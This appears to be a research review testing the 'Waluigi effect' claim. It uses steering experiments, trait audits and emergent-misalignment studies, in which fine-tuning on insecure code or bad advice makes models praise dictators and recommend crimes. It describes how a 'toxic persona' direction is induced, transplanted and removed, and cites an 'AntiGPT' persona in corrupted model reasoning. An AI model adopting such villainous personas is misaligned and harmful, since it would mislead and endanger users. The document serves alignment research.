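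There don't seem to be any published measurements of whether models reach the opposite character more easily than unrelated personas. An experiment by R. Vetter and colleagues is a partial substitute. They steered three of their models with 50 randomly chosen features each and with features chosen for their villainous meaning. At the best strength that kept the text coherent, random features made 0.06% to 0.20% of answers misaligned on average, and the chosen ones 2.2% to 4.6%. Disturbing a model evidently isn't enough to make it villainous. But a random feature isn't a persona, so this doesn't show whether a model becomes a villain more easily than it becomes an unrelated character, such as a pirate.

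For the comparison before and after post-training, the best data come from Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, and steered with

h′ = h + cμv/‖v‖

where μ is the typical length of the activations in the model they were steering. This makes c comparable between checkpoints. They kept c fixed for each trait and measured how far the trait's score rose, which is a little different from finding the push needed. The traits were evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

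OLMo's post-training has three stages: imitating example answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. After the first stage, the same push brought out less impoliteness but more evil, sycophancy and humour. The second stage reduced evil and sycophancy, and the third changed little.

Nardo's claim predicts the rise in evil after imitation. But humour rose too, and it isn't the opposite of anything the Assistant is supposed to be. Impoliteness became harder to bring out, even though it is the opposite of the polite examples the model had just imitated. Evil also became harder to bring out once training directly favoured harmless answers over harmful ones.

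Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the rise to vectors being easier to extract from chat models. That can't explain the rise in tests where every stage received vectors from the base model. The test format may matter more, since the base model continued descriptions of a character called Alex while the later models answered as a chatbot. On a second model, Apertus-8B, post-training generally suppressed traits less, but it made most of the earlier evil vectors almost useless.

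The before-and-after data for single traits are some evidence against the claim. They don't cover a whole inverted persona, and humour is the only trait that could serve as an unrelated one.

Researchers have studied prompts less. Lu and colleagues' tests with harmful characters showed that it isn't hard to prompt a model into playing a villain. Vetter and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yi and colleagues, which found that safety alignment limits how faithfully models play overtly malevolent characters. This is the reverse of what the Waluigi claim predicts. Nobody appears to have compared how long a prompt must be to reach an inverted persona and an unrelated one, in either a base model or a post-trained one.

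### Traits that the defaults exclude

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, published in July 2026, audited 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, with a judge scoring each trait from 0 to 100. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models don't normally show, which seems at first to support the Waluigi claim. The audit calls a trait natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points under the strongest steering. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10. An intractable one starts below 70 and hardly moves, or the recipe fails to produce a usable vector for it.

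| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | 1 | 6 |

The natural traits include all nine that concern work as an agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, and most of those for teaching young children, such as patience. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results rated 17 traits of a therapist's manner, seven as desirable and ten as undesirable. Six of the desirable traits were natural in both models, and none of the undesirable ones were.

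The largest average gains were:

- Qwen3-8B: hyperbolic (42 points), impolite (41), rigid about protocol (39), hallucinating (39), over-identifying with the patient (37)
- gpt-oss-20b: hyperbolic (46), creative and playful (40), excessively validating (35), sycophantic (33), over-interpreting (30)

Evil resisted the standard recipe in gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers found another way to bring it out.

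Much of this pattern probably arises because some scores had more room to rise than others, especially since the definition of "natural" requires a small gain. Dividing each gain by the room available would be fairer. A trait that rises from 92 to 98 gains 75% of the room it had, while one that rises from 10 to 50 gains only 44%, although its raw gain is almost seven times as large. A ceiling can't explain why some scores fell. Steering gpt-oss-20b towards empathy lowered its empathy score by 8 points, and steering it towards humour lowered its humour score by 27. The strongest push may have been too strong for these traits.

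Even without a ceiling, the list would fit the Waluigi claim poorly. Impoliteness and hallucination are fair candidates for reversed virtues, but hyperbole and playfulness are not. Sycophancy and excessive validation look more like the Assistant's warmth taken too far than like its opposite. The traits that resisted steering also fit the claim poorly, because they mostly related to harm or bad clinical practice. If training against a trait made it easier to reach, these should have been among the easiest. The map also includes no base models, so it can't show what post-training changed.

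### Villains from narrow training

Emergent misalignment is the strongest evidence that training can turn a well-behaved model into something like a villain. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

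Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* with 6,000 wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance or one of several other subjects. When they mixed in correct answers, it was enough for 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers to be wrong.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for features inside the model that had become more active. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared.

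Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on different bad data converge on nearly the same direction. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes this direction as one that researchers can steer with or remove. Nadaf measured the convergence in three models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. The models scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means they had shifted in the same direction, while a comparison with random weight changes gave 0.11.

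Several 2026 studies tested how much normal behaviour comes back when researchers act against the direction in a finished model. The studies used different questions and judges, so the rates in different rows aren't comparable.

| Study | Misaligned answers after bad training | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetter and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 17% to 28% | subtracting one feature | about 1% |
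| Drake and Eberstadt, Qwen2.5 | 21% | removing the component along the direction | 10% |
| Nadaf, Qwen2.5-14B | 27.7% | removing the component in a four-dimensional subspace | about a third less |

Vetter and colleagues' models had each been trained on 5,400 subtly harmful answers, and training on matched good answers left misalignment at 0.4% or lower. Not every feature worked in both directions. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that best caused misalignment failed to cure it across all three kinds of bad data.

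How easily a model turns bad also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code. With LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, 3.4% of answers were misaligned. When they updated all the weights on the same data, 0.3% were misaligned, and the activations shifted slightly away from the misaligned persona. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice did cause misalignment, at a rate of about 24%.

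One of their experiments looks much like a Waluigi effect. They subtracted the misaligned direction throughout training on bad medical advice, and the finished model was misaligned about 50% of the time, compared with 24% without the subtraction. Subtracting random vectors of the same size didn't raise the rate. Training probably compensated for the subtraction. Suppose a model writes bad advice most easily at +1 along the direction. If researchers subtract 1 during training, the weights have to learn +2 to get there, and the model is left at +2 when the subtraction stops. On this explanation, subtracting the direction increased misalignment only because the model was being trained to give bad advice. Training on good examples wouldn't require this compensation.

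### Undoing the change

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it misaligned, and found that further training quickly reversed this. About 120 examples of secure code brought misalignment down to 0.1%, and the same number of correct health answers brought it down to 0.5%. Some other kinds of bad behaviour didn't fully return to normal even after longer training.

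The researchers didn't look for the smallest number of bad examples that would misalign the model, and the good examples were returning it to a character it had played before. The results therefore don't show that good behaviour is 50 times as easy to reach as bad behaviour.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore the model, which then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the restored model again, and they conclude that the rapid recovery was largely an effect of length. Nadaf reads the result more narrowly, as removing the apparent immunity to further bad training but not the misalignment itself.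 The study used a different model and different data from OpenAI's, but it makes the figure of 120 examples less secure.

### Whether the good character made a difference

These results fit the Waluigi claim, but they also fit a rival explanation proposed by Wang and colleagues. A model learns some bad characters in pretraining. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a bad character because that character makes wrong answers more likely, and the model then takes on the rest of the character's behaviour too. If this is right, the bad character would be just as easy to select in a model that nobody had trained to be good.

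Both explanations predict a shared direction for misalignment, so finding one doesn't show which is right. Finding that the direction exists before the bad fine-tuning doesn't settle it either, because Nadaf extracted the subspace from a finished chat model and acknowledges that it could date from pretraining or post-training.

Models with less safety training provide a better test of whether safety training makes a villainous character easier to reach. If it does, safety-trained models should be easier to misalign, but they weren't in either of two experiments by Wang and colleagues. In the first, they fine-tuned a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests, on bad advice. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. In the second, they used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from o3-mini, a reasoning model, and the helpful-only version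 became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

This is the best evidence against the Waluigi explanation, but it is incomplete because a helpful-only model has still learned to be a helpful assistant, which is a good character of a kind. The helpful-only GPT-4o was also slightly more misaligned to begin with, scoring 7% on the misalignment test before any bad training.

Base models come closer to having no good character. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted a working evil vector from OLMo-3 after 0.22% of its pretraining, long before its developers trained it as an assistant. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but they could make the finished chat model more evil. Drake and Eberstadt took a misaligned direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. This made 2.8%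 of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that the direction partly predates post-training.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pre-trained model's activations on a question help predict how aligned its answer will be after bad fine-tuning. This would make sense if the pre-trained model already contained a villainous character, but it could also mean that some questions tend to get worse answers than others.

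Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents, a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data, for possible sources of the villain character. The documents that most strongly activated the misaligned features were often stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably misalign the models, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. Training may therefore select a villain learned from stories easily only when the training data is in the right form.

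The villain mostly doesn't resemble the Assistant's opposite, which suggests that it isn't simply the Assistant in reverse. Besides the toxic persona, Wang and colleagues' ten strongest features include several for sarcasm and one for scathing reviews. In the Gemma 2 model that Vetter and colleagues studied, the three strongest features produced dreams of being worshipped, lectures on how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilisation.

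Nadaf's subspace overlaps with the direction for the default Assistant, with an average cosine of 0.565. Removing the subspace from the activations while fine-tuning the model on a narrow bad behaviour reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Misalignment still fell to zero when Nadaf first excluded the part of the subspace that overlaps with the Assistant direction, so the villain seems to depend on something other than the reversed Assistant Axis. However, the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad adviser.

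One finding hints otherwise. Wang and colleagues found references to personas such as "AntiGPT", whose name suggests an inverted ChatGPT, in the reasoning of the corrupted o3-mini models. Presumably people invented this character in response to ChatGPT, and the model learned it from their writing. A good character may therefore help create its opposite by giving people something to invert. This is closer to Nardo's argument about heroes and villains in stories than to the one about signs.

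Both explanations assume that the model switches from one intact character to another. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart. It proposes testing this by training the model, during that fine-tuning, to keep answering questionnaires in character as it did before. If the Assistant still turned bad, the damage wouldn't be necessary for the change.

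The most direct test of the Waluigi claim would measure how many training examples a model needs to become an inverted Assistant. Drake and Eberstadt already have much of the design, since they fine-tuned base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B on the same data in the same plain-text format. Researchers could train both versions on increasing numbers of examples of an inverted Assistant, then do the same for a few unrelated characters, such as a pirate or a gloomy poet. If the claim is right, the chat version would need fewer examples than the base version to become the inverted Assistant, and this difference would be larger than for the pirate or the poet.
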